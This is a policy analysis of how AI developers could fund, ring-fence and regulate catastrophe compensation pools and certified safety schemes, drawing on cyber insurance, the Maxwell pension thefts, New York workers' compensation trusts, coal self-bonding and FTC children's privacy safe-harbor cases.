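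Cyber insurance offers the closest evidence, though people interpret it differently. Trout and colleagues compare the share of premium income that large American cyber insurers paid out in claims and related costs. The gap between the best-performing quarter of insurers and the worst grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge of ransomware attacks. Trout and colleagues attribute the best insurers' results to their choice of customers, security requirements and advice. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy.

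In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

The figures from Trout and colleagues don't refute this. An insurer can keep its payouts low by turning away careless customers without making them safer. The insured German businesses may also have been more careful than others before they bought insurance. A regulator should value an insurer's willingness to cover a scheme as a second opinion, but the insurer's inspections need the same checks as any other verifier's.

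### Proposals for AI pools

Trout and colleagues propose that frontier developers insure one another against catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses. Developers would also have to buy private liability insurance, and the federal government would back the cover for extreme events.

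The five-developer arithmetic supports Stetler's use of a pool for everyday losses, because pooling saves most when losses are independent, and everyday losses are more likely to be independent than catastrophes. The case for a catastrophe mutual rests more on how it would change developers' behavior. If one developer's $1 billion loss costs each of the other four $200 million, they have a good reason to check what it is doing. A proposal in Lawfare would create the same incentive without requiring a fund, by making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company couldn't afford to cover.

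Sharing losses also reduces a developer's incentive to avoid causing them. A developer that would pay $1 billion on its own pays $200 million in the pool. The scheme could correct this by making each participant pay the first part of its own losses and by charging more to participants with poor results from verifiers.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors pay in advance, and the money stays in a separate trust. They earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using these bonds for AI. In the five-developer example, a $4 billion bond could cover losses beyond a $1 billion fund, and it would pay out even if all the developers were in financial trouble. But investors would want a high return for a risk that they can't measure and that developers understand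 better. According to Trout and colleagues, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer of coverage for losses beyond what the industry can pay, but wait for better incident data before setting it up. Fathom, the non-profit behind SB 813, funded the CSIS report, which also recommends licensing the kind of verifiers that Fathom promotes. The advice to wait is reasonable for a national programme, because a government guarantee at the wrong price could encourage the risks it covers. In the meantime, a state regulator would have to decide on an application with no federal money behind the scheme.

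None of these proposals appears to have become a working pool by early December 2026. Until one does, a regulator should size a scheme's fund for the shared event, unless the operator can show that the chance of that event is well below 0.5% a year. For the five developers, that could mean $1 billion paid in upfront and another $4 billion in retrospective calls ($800 million each). Since one of the five might be unable to pay, the contracts should allow calls of up to $1 billion each, so that the other four could raise the $4 billion. The contracts should also require payment within months, because victims can't wait seven years for medical care. The paid-in money also needs protection from a failing sponsor's creditors.

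Even then, a $20 billion disaster would leave $15 billion of losses uncovered. If a certificate relies on the fund, victims should therefore be able to sue the responsible developer for whatever the fund doesn't pay.

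## Keeping pooled money safe from its sponsors

A $1 billion compensation fund offers little protection if the developers that paid into it can borrow the money back. A pool's sponsors, the companies that set it up and finance it, are also the companies most likely to want the money in a bad year. Ring-fencing legally separates the fund's assets from the sponsors' own, so that neither the sponsors nor their creditors can take them.

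### How ring-fencing works

If five developers each keep a $200 million safety reserve in their own bank accounts, they still own the money. They can spend it, and their creditors can take it if they go bankrupt. To prevent this, the developers can transfer the money to a trust, where trustees legally own it but must use it for somebody else's benefit. A bankrupt developer's creditors generally can't take money that the developer no longer owns.

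The trustees can still give the pooled money away. If they are the developers' finance directors, they may approve a supposedly temporary loan to their own employers. Independent trustees don't work for a sponsor or own its shares, and the sponsors can't dismiss them for refusing such a loan.

A ban on lending to sponsors or investing in them means the trustees never have to decide whether to do so. It also stops the fund from losing value just when it has to pay claims, because a developer's shares will probably fall if its model causes a disaster.

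A trust protects only what the sponsors have already paid in. Suppose a developer fails with $2 billion in assets and $10 billion in debts, including $200 million that it owes the fund. If the fund ranks equally with the other creditors, it gets 20% of what it is owed, or $40 million. If the law puts the fund first, it can recover the full $200 million. A developer could get much the same result by pledging specific assets to the fund in advance, although its lenders would probably charge more.

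Outside valuation prevents a fund from appearing fully funded when it isn't. Someone with no stake in the result has to confirm that the assets exist and estimate what they would sell for and what the fund owes. A top-up rule then requires the sponsors to make up any shortfall by a deadline. Without this rule, the shortfall could keep growing even though the valuer reports it every year.

### Cash and promises of cash

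Operators may describe several quite different things as the fund's "resources".

| What the fund has | Who must pay when a claim arrives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds in the trust | The fund itself | Trustees misuse the money, or there was too little |
| A developer's promise to pay | The developer | The developer goes bankrupt |
| A parent guarantee | The company that owns the developer | The parent gets into trouble too |
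| A letter of credit | A bank | It expires before the fund uses it, or the bank fails |
| An insurance policy | An insurer | The policy excludes the loss, or the insurer disputes the claim |

A parent guarantee is worth most when the parent has large businesses unrelated to AI. If the developer is nearly all the parent owns, the guarantee adds very little.

Under a letter of credit, a bank must pay when the fund presents the agreed documents, and must then recover the money from the developer. The bank charges a fee for taking on the risk that the developer can't repay. The bank will most want to end the arrangement when the developer's finances are weakest, so the fund should have the right to collect the full amount if the bank won't renew the letter.

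Insurance can provide much more money than the developer has, but only for losses the policy covers. It is a poor source of cash in the first week after an incident.

Retrospective calls are promises by developers. In the five-developer example, the fund would hold $1 billion and rely on calls for the other $4 billion, so ring-fencing would protect only a fifth of the total.

### The Maxwell pension funds

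Company pension funds in Britain were already trusts when Robert Maxwell, the owner of the Daily Mirror, plundered several of them. After his death in 1991, it emerged that he had taken about £450 million from the pension funds of three companies, according to Pensions Expert's *Govt writes off £483,000 as Aon completes Maxwell scheme wind-up*. PrintWeek's *Maxwell report too lengthy and costly*, an article on the government inspectors' report, put the figure at £400 million.

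Maxwell ran his companies and their pension funds as one business and moved assets between them as it suited him, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. The Mirror fund was lending to his private companies by 1985. The loans were unsecured, and temporary repayments at the end of the scheme's year hid them from members, according to PrintWeek's *Maxwell report to be released soon*. The CFO reported that in February 1986 the fund also bought a building for £17.1 million and leased it to another Maxwell company.

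A valuer who checked the accounts only at year-end would have found the money there. An AI fund should therefore keep its assets with an outside bank that confirms the balances directly to the valuer, on dates the sponsors don't know in advance. The ban on lending also has to cover leases and purchases, which can move money to a sponsor just as effectively.

Having beneficiaries as trustees didn't prevent the thefts from the Maxwell pension funds. Peter Lilley, the minister responsible for pensions, told Parliament that at least half the funds' trustees were scheme members (Hansard, 1993). Members have a strong reason to protect their own pensions, but they can't if someone else controls the bank accounts and the information.

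Lilley was responding to a committee under Professor Roy Goode, which had made 218 recommendations. The committee wanted to keep trust law, let members choose some trustees, set a minimum level of funding, and compensate members for fraud and theft. Goode thought these measures would probably have created enough obstacles to stop Maxwell. They did less for members whose employer was honest but went bankrupt.

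### The minimum funding rule and the protection fund

The Pensions Act 1995 created a minimum funding requirement, which took effect in April 1997. This set how much money schemes had to hold, whereas the reference scheme test applied only to the pensions they promised. But a scheme could meet the minimum and still be unable to pay everyone if the employer failed.

Suppose an insurer would charge £100 million to take over a scheme's pensions. The minimum funding requirement is only £70 million, because it is based on the scheme continuing and earning good investment returns. While the employer is in business, it can add money if the returns disappoint. If the employer fails, a scheme holding only the minimum has to buy the pensions from an insurer and is £30 million short.

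The shortfall fell mainly on people who were still working, because schemes generally paid those who had already retired first. If a scheme had £70 million and its retirees' pensions cost £50 million, £20 million would be left for workers whose pensions also cost £50 million. Those workers would get 40% of what they were promised, even though the scheme fully met the legal minimum.

More than 85,000 people lost benefits when their schemes closed, according to Eurofound's *Government criticised over occupational pension schemes*. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, examined their case in *Trusting in the pensions promise* (2006). She found maladministration in official leaflets, which had given an incomplete and often inaccurate picture of how safe these pensions were, and in how the government decided to weaken the minimum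 in 2002. Ministers had followed the actuaries' advice in 2002, but not in 2000 or 2003, when the actuaries recommended strengthening the minimum.

The government blamed the employers and trustees, and replied that very few of the schemes in the investigation had been at the minimum when they closed. Campaigners said the schemes had complied with the rule. Both could be right, because a scheme below the minimum still complied if it was catching up on schedule. A scheme below 90% had three years to reach that level.

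A certificate could mislead people in the same way as the leaflets. A regulator that certifies a scheme partly because of its fund should publish both whether the fund meets the required minimum and how much it could pay if every sponsor failed tomorrow.

A compulsory Pension Protection Fund opened on April 6, 2005. It charges pension schemes a levy and pays compensation if an employer becomes insolvent and its scheme can't afford a set level of benefits. Schemes that had begun to close before that date had to rely on a separate, more limited assistance programme.

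Britain also made it more expensive for employers to leave a shared pension scheme. From September 2005, a departing employer owed its share of the full cost of buying the pensions from an insurer, rather than its share of the minimum funding requirement (Association of Corporate Treasurers, 2005). An AI pool needs a similar rule, because otherwise a developer that learns of a dangerous flaw could leave before anyone makes a claim.

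### The New York trusts

Employers in New York have to cover injured workers' medical care and benefits. Many did so through group self-insured trusts, in which businesses from similar trades paid into one fund. The state's Workers' Compensation Board approved and supervised the trusts. They had more than 18,000 member employers at their peak in 2007, according to ProgramBusiness' *Private Workers’ Comp Co-ops Face Growing Insolvency, Small Businesses Owe Millions* (2010).

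Fifteen trusts became insolvent in 2007 and 2008, with a combined deficit of $498 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's (2010) summary of a state task force report.

Many trusts had charged too little, which can take years to show. For example, a trust might collect $9 million a year from its members when each year's injuries will eventually cost it $12 million, paid in equal parts over ten years. In the first year it pays out only $1.2 million, so it appears well funded. Payments don't exceed contributions until the eighth year. At the end of the seventh, the trust's bank balance is still growing, but it is $21 million less than the trust owes for injuries that have already happened, ignoring interest.

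The people who ran the trusts had reasons to keep contributions low. The trustees of a builders' trust rejected their administrator's recommendation to raise contributions because they were afraid of losing members. Members began leaving in 2004 anyway, and the trust was insolvent by early 2009. Some administrators of other trusts earned a percentage of each year's contributions regardless of how well the trust was funded, so they gained from signing up more employers.

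That point about pay comes from the New York regulator's list of lessons, which CHSWC, a California state commission, published in its *Report on Self Insurance Groups* (2009). The regulator also warned about trusts that counted uncollected money as an asset, and about unrealistic discount rates. A discount rate reduces a future bill to reflect the interest money can earn in the meantime. At 5% a year, a $10 million payment due in ten years counts as $6.1 million today. At 10% it counts as $3.9 million, so an optimistic rate can make the debt look more than a third smaller.

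The state was slow to notice the shortfalls. The board received its first audited reports in May 2003, nearly a decade after the trusts became popular, and more than a dozen trusts had deficits. Some groups remained in trouble for years because they wanted to fix their deficits only by charging members more in future, and the necessary increases eventually became too large for members to bear.

Compensation Risk Managers (CRM) administered at least seven of the trusts that defaulted. The task force found "little to no indication" of distress on that scale in the reports the state had received. CRM gave up its licence in a settlement of charges that included setting inadequate reserves and submitting false information, but admitted no wrongdoing, according to PropertyCasualty360's *N.Y. WC Trust CRM Surrenders License* (2008).

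Former members of one CRM trust also blamed the board. They alleged that it had known the trust was insolvent from its first year and had assured them that nothing was wrong (*Riccelli Enters., Inc. v State of New York Workers' Comp. Bd*, New York Supreme Court, 2012). The board denied this, and the decision dealt with procedural questions, not whether the allegations were true.

### What joint liability was worth

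The trusts' members were jointly and severally liable, so each could have to pay the whole deficit if the others didn't. In theory, this strongly protects injured workers. The builders' trust had 311 members and at least $20 million in liabilities, or about $64,000 per member. Only 143 members had made any payments. If those 143 had to cover everything, they would owe an average of about $140,000 each.

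Members often did not know they had taken on this risk. One couple's business had $7,500 in claims during its existence and paid almost $71,000 for its cover. The state then billed the couple for another $53,000.

By May 2010, the state had billed members of the failed trusts $497.9 million and collected $33.8 million, or 6.8%. By late 2013, it was suing about 2,500 businesses and offering others up to ten years to pay (Insurance Journal, 2013). The state also issued $370 million in bonds to buy insurance for the injured workers' claims, and employers were to repay the cost over time (Claims Journal, *N.Y. Issues Bonds to Resolve Workers’ Comp Claims*, 2014).

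This eventually worked. The outstanding liability fell from more than $900 million to $34 million, according to WorkCompCentral's *Liabilities From Insolvent Trusts Now Down to $34 Million, Board Reports* (2018). But it took a decade and a government able to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI pool that depended on joint liability could leave victims waiting just as long, unless a public body agreed beforehand to advance the money.

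The Self-Insurance Institute of America, an industry group, called the task force's proposal to end the programme an overreaction to negligence at some trusts, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The objection has some merit, since one administrator ran several trusts that had surpluses. But a lawyer for some surviving trusts complained that their yearly state charge had jumped from $155,000 to $12.1 million, which he said matched the failed trusts' shortfalls. If well-run trusts have to pay for badly run ones, a few failures can ruin the arrangement for everybody. New York allows no new groups, according to Big I New York, an insurance agents' association.

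### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal companies must restore the land they mine. Before they start mining, they must give the regulator a financial guarantee so that the regulator can restore the land if they don't. Most buy a surety bond, under which a specialist company agrees to pay. Federal law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is only the coal company's own promise to pay.

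GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) describes the conditions a company had to meet to self-bond. It needed a history of solvency and continuous operation, and had to pass one of several financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds couldn't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. Even so, net worth can fall quickly while the cost of restoring the land stays the same. A company worth $4 billion could self-bond for $1 billion. If a fall in the coal market then cut its worth to $1 billion, the self-bonds would equal its entire net worth.

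Three of the country's largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, when they had about $2 billion in self-bonds. In 2015 Wyoming decided that one operator no longer qualified and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond. The operator went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because the state thought an operating mine was more likely to pay for the restoration than a closed one. In return, the state got priority over other creditors for $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond.

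The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming's order. By October 2017, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers seem to have avoided paying. This was because the companies survived bankruptcy, and the self-bonds did nothing to help them survive.

GAO identified several reasons why regulators had struggled to see the danger. The companies' financial information was historical. A subsidiary could look healthy while its parent was in trouble and might draw on the subsidiary's assets, but the rules didn't require the subsidiary to report on its parent. Each state looked mostly at a company's guarantees in that state, so nobody could easily tell whether its combined guarantees across states exceeded the 25% limit. A state that certifies an AI fund should therefore ask what else each developer has guaranteed, and to whom.

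A guarantee from somebody else can also be too small. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the restoration in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators didn't yet know whether it would be enough in the rest.

GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonds. Its earlier *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (GAO, 2016) found that coal was the only mining or energy industry it reviewed where federal rules allowed them. The government had ended them for hardrock mining, which includes gold and copper, in 2001, reasoning that a company strong enough to guarantee itself shouldn't have much trouble getting a guarantee from someone else.

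### A checklist for an AI pool

Suppose the fictional Prairie Scheme adds a $1 billion compensation fund. The fund holds $250 million in government bonds and $450 million in shares of its five participants, and has lent $200 million to one participant's parent company. The remaining $100 million is contributions that participants have promised but not paid. The participants also promise another $4 billion through retrospective calls.

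| Check | Prairie fund | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money? | A trust | None needed |
| Who controls payments? | The participants' finance directors | Independent trustees, whom sponsors can't dismiss without the regulator's consent |
| Can money flow back to sponsors? | Yes, through shares and loans | Sell the shares, recover the loan, and ban both, along with leases and purchases |
| What counts towards the $1 billion? | Everything, at full value | Count unpaid contributions and anything that depends on a sponsor as zero |
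| Who values the fund, and when? | The operator, every December 31 | An outside valuer, with unannounced checks of bank balances |
| How fast must sponsors fill a gap? | "As soon as practicable" | Within 90 days, with a penalty for missing the deadline |
| What supports the retrospective calls? | The developers' own promises | Letters of credit from several banks |
| What does a departing sponsor owe? | Nothing | Its full share of losses from models released while it was a member |
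| What happens if the fund runs out? | No plan | A named backstop, or a clear right for victims to sue |

The fund's largest loss would come from its shares. If a flaw common to all five developers' models caused a disaster and the participants' shares fell by 70%, the fund's holding would be worth $135 million. The parent company might also fail and repay only 20% of its loan, or $40 million, and only half of the unpaid contributions might arrive. The fund would then have $475 million, including its bonds, which is less than half of what it reported the day before. It might get even less if it had to sell a large block of shares quickly.

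The regulator should care about what the fund is worth after a disaster, and AI shares do best in the years without one. The participants could reply that the shares have risen a great deal, so the fund might have $2 billion by the time anybody needs it, but a disaster could reverse those gains. Buying an index of the whole stock market would reduce the problem without removing it, because the index would probably include several participants and their suppliers.

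If the valuer counts only the government bonds, the fund has $250 million and each participant must contribute another $150 million. The regulator should refuse to rely on the fund until the participants have paid. They could use the proceeds from selling the shares, provided the cash goes to the trust.

The retrospective calls also need backing before a developer gets into trouble. If the regulator demanded letters of credit only afterwards, it would repeat Wyoming's mistake, since by then no bank may want to provide them. The regulator could require letters of credit for half of each developer's possible call from the start, and for the rest when its credit rating falls to a level that is still comfortably sound. The banks also need to be reasonably independent of the industry, because one that has lent heavily to AI developers might itself be in difficulty after a disaster that hit all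 five developers.

### The cost of idle money

Developers can fairly complain about the cost of keeping money in the fund. If raising money costs them 12% a year and the fund's government bonds pay 4%, keeping $1 billion in the fund costs $80 million a year, or $16 million for each of the five developers, even if nobody ever makes a claim. They might have spent some of that money on safety research.

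New York's regulator made a similar argument in 2007 about large employers that insured themselves individually. It wanted to replace their full security deposits with a shared guarantee pool, and charge each employer according to its credit rating and the risk it brought. This would have released nearly $2 billion in letters of credit and surety bonds, according to Insurance Journal (2007). The argument is stronger when a pool has many members whose failures are largely unrelated, so it is much weaker for five AI developers with similar models.

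Letters of credit are the simplest way to cut the cost. If a bank charged 2% a year, $1 billion in letters of credit would cost $20 million instead of $80 million. The fund should still hold enough cash for urgent work and early claims, because even a reliable bank needs time to pay.

Small developers would find it harder to join the pool. A start-up may not have $200 million, and a bank that knows little about AI may refuse it a letter of credit even if the start-up is careful. If only the largest companies can afford to join, the pool becomes the barrier to entry that makers of open models already fear.

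Contributions could depend on risk, measured by what a developer's models can do, how widely people use them and what verifiers have found. A developer responsible for 2% of the pool's estimated risk would pay $20 million towards a $1 billion fund. Revenue alone would be a poor measure, because a small company could release a very dangerous model. If such a company can't afford its share, the regulator has to either let larger participants subsidise it or accept a scheme that some companies can't afford to join.

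Letting new participants pay in instalments, perhaps over five years, would help too. A letter of credit or a guarantee from the larger participants would cover the balance, so the fund would be fully backed from the first day. The contracts should also cap what a small participant can owe for other companies' losses, perhaps at three times its own contribution. New York's small employers had no such cap, and the state collected very little from most of them. A cap would lower the pool's total on paper, but it probably wouldn't much reduce the money actually collected.

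Participants may also resent paying into a fund that never returns any money. The trustees could return surplus money, but slowly, because a few years of low claims are weak evidence that claims will stay low. New York's later rules made its trusts wait two years after the end of a financial year before returning any surplus, and then return no more than 25% of it a year. An AI fund should probably wait longer, since one bad year could use up all its money.

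## Enforcing, suspending and withdrawing a certificate

Before granting a certificate, the regulator should decide what will happen if a developer pays its full share into a compensation fund but skips a safety test that the scheme requires. The certificate excuses the developer from statutory duties, so the public needs some other protection if the scheme fails.

Suppose the Prairie Scheme has made its repairs and Illinois has certified it. One participant then releases a model without the outside test. The operator can deal with that without affecting the other four developers. If the operator learns of the missing test and does nothing, the problem is with the scheme itself, and the certificate is in doubt for all five developers. A certificate can also go out of date even if everyone follows the rules. If the legislature cut the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 48, the scheme's 72-hour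 rule would no longer match the law.

| What goes wrong | Who is likely to notice | Who can punish it | What law applies next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant breaks the scheme's rules | Verifiers, employees, the operator | The operator, and the state if the breach also violates a statute | The scheme's rules, or the statute if the participant loses its place |
| The operator ignores breaches | The regulator, through validation checks and complaints | The regulator | The scheme's rules while the operator makes repairs, then the statute if it fails |
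| The scheme's rules and the statute stop matching | The operator and the regulator, by comparing the texts | Nobody, unless the operator hid a change | The statute, for the duties that no longer match |

Withdrawing the certificate because one participant broke the rules would punish four companies that kept them, but fining that participant would do nothing about an operator that ignores breaches.

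### Penalties for a participant

Once a developer tells Illinois that it will follow a designated federal document, breaking the document's requirements violates the state act. If the legislature extended the equivalence clause to a private scheme, breaking the scheme's rules would also violate the act. That would help with detection, because the act's protection for safety staff who report violations would then cover reports about breaches of the scheme's rules.

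Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, so Illinois's emergency management agency has to persuade the attorney general to act. The agency can impose one small fine itself, after a hearing, of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply only to failures by large developers that the act lists. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report critical incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

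A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The same fine is 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue.

The draft Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts this with the much lower limits in the state laws.

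| Maximum penalty for one violation | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Federal draft, lasting 30 days: $30 million | 6% | 0.06% |
| Federal draft, lasting a year: $365 million | 73% | 0.73% |

The Illinois act doesn't specify whether a report that arrives 30 days late is one violation or 30. Since the legislature set the small disclosure fine per day and the larger penalties per violation, a court would probably treat the late report as one violation.

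A fine of this size won't deter much by itself. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 million by skipping an outside test and releasing a model early, and the state has a 50% chance of finding out and winning in court. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. Fines under the federal draft would reach $20 million after 20 days, while Illinois caps its first fine at $1 million. A cap based on revenue, like the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover, would allow a fine of about $1.5 billion for a company of OpenAI's size.

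A developer stands to lose more than the fine, because a state lawsuit also brings bad publicity, and injured people may be able to use what it uncovers in their own claims. Very large fines can also discourage developers from admitting mistakes. The regulator could ask for a small penalty when a participant promptly reports its own breach and a much larger one when it hides the breach.

Court orders may matter more than fines. According to the section-by-section summary on Representative Obernolte's website, the federal draft would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, which can require a developer to stop doing something or to take steps it has neglected. Verifiers could also refer some violations directly to the attorneys general. The penalty section of the Illinois act provides only for monetary penalties.

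The scheme's operator also needs sanctions milder than expulsion. The Prairie Scheme has only five participants, so its operator would rarely want to expel one. The US children's privacy rule, in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* (2026), lets an approved programme discipline members in other ways. These include publishing what it did about a breach, compensating consumers, arranging voluntary payments to the US Treasury, and referring repeat offenders to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The operator of an AI scheme could publish breaches and refer repeat offenders without expelling anyone.

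### When the operator fails: TRUSTe and Aristotle

The FTC has dealt with two operators of approved children's privacy programmes that seemed to check their members poorly. When it approved one of them, Aristotle, in 2012, the FTC explained that members would in most circumstances face the programme's own discipline instead of a formal government investigation. Members would therefore probably go unchecked if the programme failed to check them.

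TRUSTe had run an approved programme since 2001 and sold privacy seals for other standards too. It said on its website that it rechecked every company with a seal each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. It kept its approval but agreed to report in more detail on its children's programme and keep full records of it for ten years.

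According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe indicated that the missed checks were less than 10% of those it had carried out in the period. That makes TRUSTe look more like a company that had fallen behind on its checks than a sham, and suggests that the FTC might reasonably have thought the programme was worth repairing. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that a coalition of advocacy groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations". TRUSTe later paid New York another $100,000 to settle a case over its privacy certification.

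The FTC's case was about deception. TRUSTe had told the public that it made yearly checks, and it had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a business. One commissioner dissented from the charge that TRUSTe had given its clients the means to mislead people. She thought this amounted to accusing TRUSTe of aiding and abetting, which the FTC has no power to pursue, according to the law firm Venable (2014). The commission approved the final order unanimously in March 2015. An AI statute should make failing to supervise participants a violation in itself, with a penalty for the operator, so that the regulator doesn't have to find a false statement by the operator before it can act.

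In early 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's reply was inadequate, so FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval, and Aristotle withdrew from the programme on June 1. The FTC described this as the first removal in the two decades since the rule took effect. A senior official blamed the "clear conflict of interest" that arises when companies pay their own supervisor.

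Aristotle denied intentionally breaking the standards and said FTC staff had never suggested that it did, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. Because Aristotle resigned, the FTC never had to prove its concerns or publish a decision on them. This saved time and money but left other programmes with little guidance on how much monitoring is enough. An AI regulator should be able to finish its investigation and publish the result even if the operator gives up the certificate first.

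### What the FTC changed in 2025

A children's privacy programme expelled the games company Miniclip in 2015, but Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024).

Former FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra saw a practical danger in such delays, because the government has only five years to seek civil penalties. In Miniclip's case, about four of those years would have passed before the false claim ended.

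The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) makes this harder to repeat. Programmes must now publish a list of their certified members and services, update it every six months, and tell the FTC each year which members have left. They must also send the FTC the complaints they receive about members' violations, explain how they decide whether to discipline a member, and report every three years on how they assess members. For AI, six months is far too long for a public list to be out of date, and an operator with five participants could update its list the same day.

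Two programmes objected to a related change that requires them to review members' data security. One, kidSAFE, said this was beyond the programmes' competence and would raise their fees. The FTC kept the requirement, reasoning that small members would be cheaper to review and that at least one programme was already doing it.

The FTC refused a request to make programmes publish their assessments of individual members because it feared exposing confidential information and thought publicity might discourage programmes from identifying problems. It also decided that a programme need not report every small correction that didn't lead to discipline. Both decisions make sense for a scheme with many members, but the FTC routinely receives only a summary of the combined assessments and has to ask for individual results. With five AI developers, a summary showing that 80% complied wouldn't identify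 the one that hadn't. The regulator should receive each assessment automatically, even if the public sees a shorter version.

### When the law or the scheme changes

California may soon provide an example of a legal change that makes a scheme no longer equivalent. The state report of November 2026 recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A scheme with a 72-hour deadline is stricter than the current 15-day limit but would not meet the proposed 48-hour limit.

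After the 2025 privacy changes, programmes had six months to propose matching rules, and the FTC then had up to 180 days to decide. The two steps could take almost a year, and kidSAFE had wanted another six months to put the new rules into effect. A year may be fair for rewriting a testing manual, but it is much too long for a shorter reporting deadline, which participants could meet by sending the same report sooner. The legislature should make simple duties like this apply to participants on the day the law changes, whatever the scheme's rulebook says.

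Changes to the scheme itself are easier for the regulator to miss. The privacy rule requires programmes to get the FTC's approval before they change their guidelines. An AI scheme would need a broader requirement, because many of the important promises are in each developer's own framework.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place for a more capable model, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that one company might not be able to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole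 industry should do.

The argument is serious, and the same policy now provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Someone could think the change was right and still want a regulator to examine it.

The change wouldn't matter in a line-by-line comparison with the Illinois law, which doesn't require developers to promise a pause. But if a regulator had accepted the promise as making up for a gap elsewhere in a scheme, the certificate would depend on a policy that no longer existed. Illinois would learn of the change too late to prevent this, because its act gives a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change.

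A certificate should require participating developers to tell the regulator before they remove or weaken any commitment on which the certificate was based. A developer would have to keep the old commitment to stay fully certified until the regulator had decided whether to accept the change. It could still change its policy without waiting, but it would lose the certificate for the duties affected. Changes that only add protection could take effect at once, with a notice to the regulator.

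### Competition law

Anthropic's reasoning also supports a common scheme, because a pause harms a developer less if its rivals have to pause too. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several industry leaders had endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown the week before, and that President Trump had called such appeals a "conspiracy".

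The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives saying similar things in public is fairly weak evidence of one. Participants in a safety scheme can't deny that there was an agreement, because they have signed one. They would have to show that the scheme's rules do more good than harm to competition. That should be easy for a shared testing method or incident log, but harder for a joint limit on releases or the expulsion of a company that competes with the participants who voted to expel it.

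State certification could help protect participants from antitrust claims, depending on how closely the state supervises the scheme. The US Supreme Court exempts private conduct from federal antitrust law when a state has clearly authorised it and actively supervises it. In 2015 the Court refused this protection to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, because the state had given the board its powers but hadn't supervised that decision. A regulator that reviews an AI scheme's important decisions, and can overturn them, would give participants a much better defence than one that only approves the rulebook. Expulsions in particular should go to an independent panel, with a right of appeal to the regulator.

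The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver for safety talks. Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow one, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work needn't wait for it. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 already gives companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and the draft Great American AI Act would extend it to 2035. This is a poor precedent for a joint pause, because sharing a warning doesn't stop anyone from selling a product. I expect guidance to be enough for tests and incident reports. If a scheme is ever to make all its participants stop at once, it would be safer for a legislature to give a public authority the power to order the pause.

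### When every developer relies on one scheme

Aristotle's departure caused little disruption. Six other approved programmes remained, and the FTC's rule still applied to Aristotle's members after they lost their favourable treatment. A departure could be more disruptive in AI, where a regulator might have only one scheme with every major developer in it.

If Illinois withdrew the Prairie Scheme's certificate, state law would immediately require each of the five developers to get an independent audit. If only two qualified firms were available, each doing one three-month audit at a time, the last developer would wait nine months for its report. Four of the five might have followed the scheme's rules perfectly. The scheme's operator would know that the regulator would be reluctant to impose this on compliant developers.

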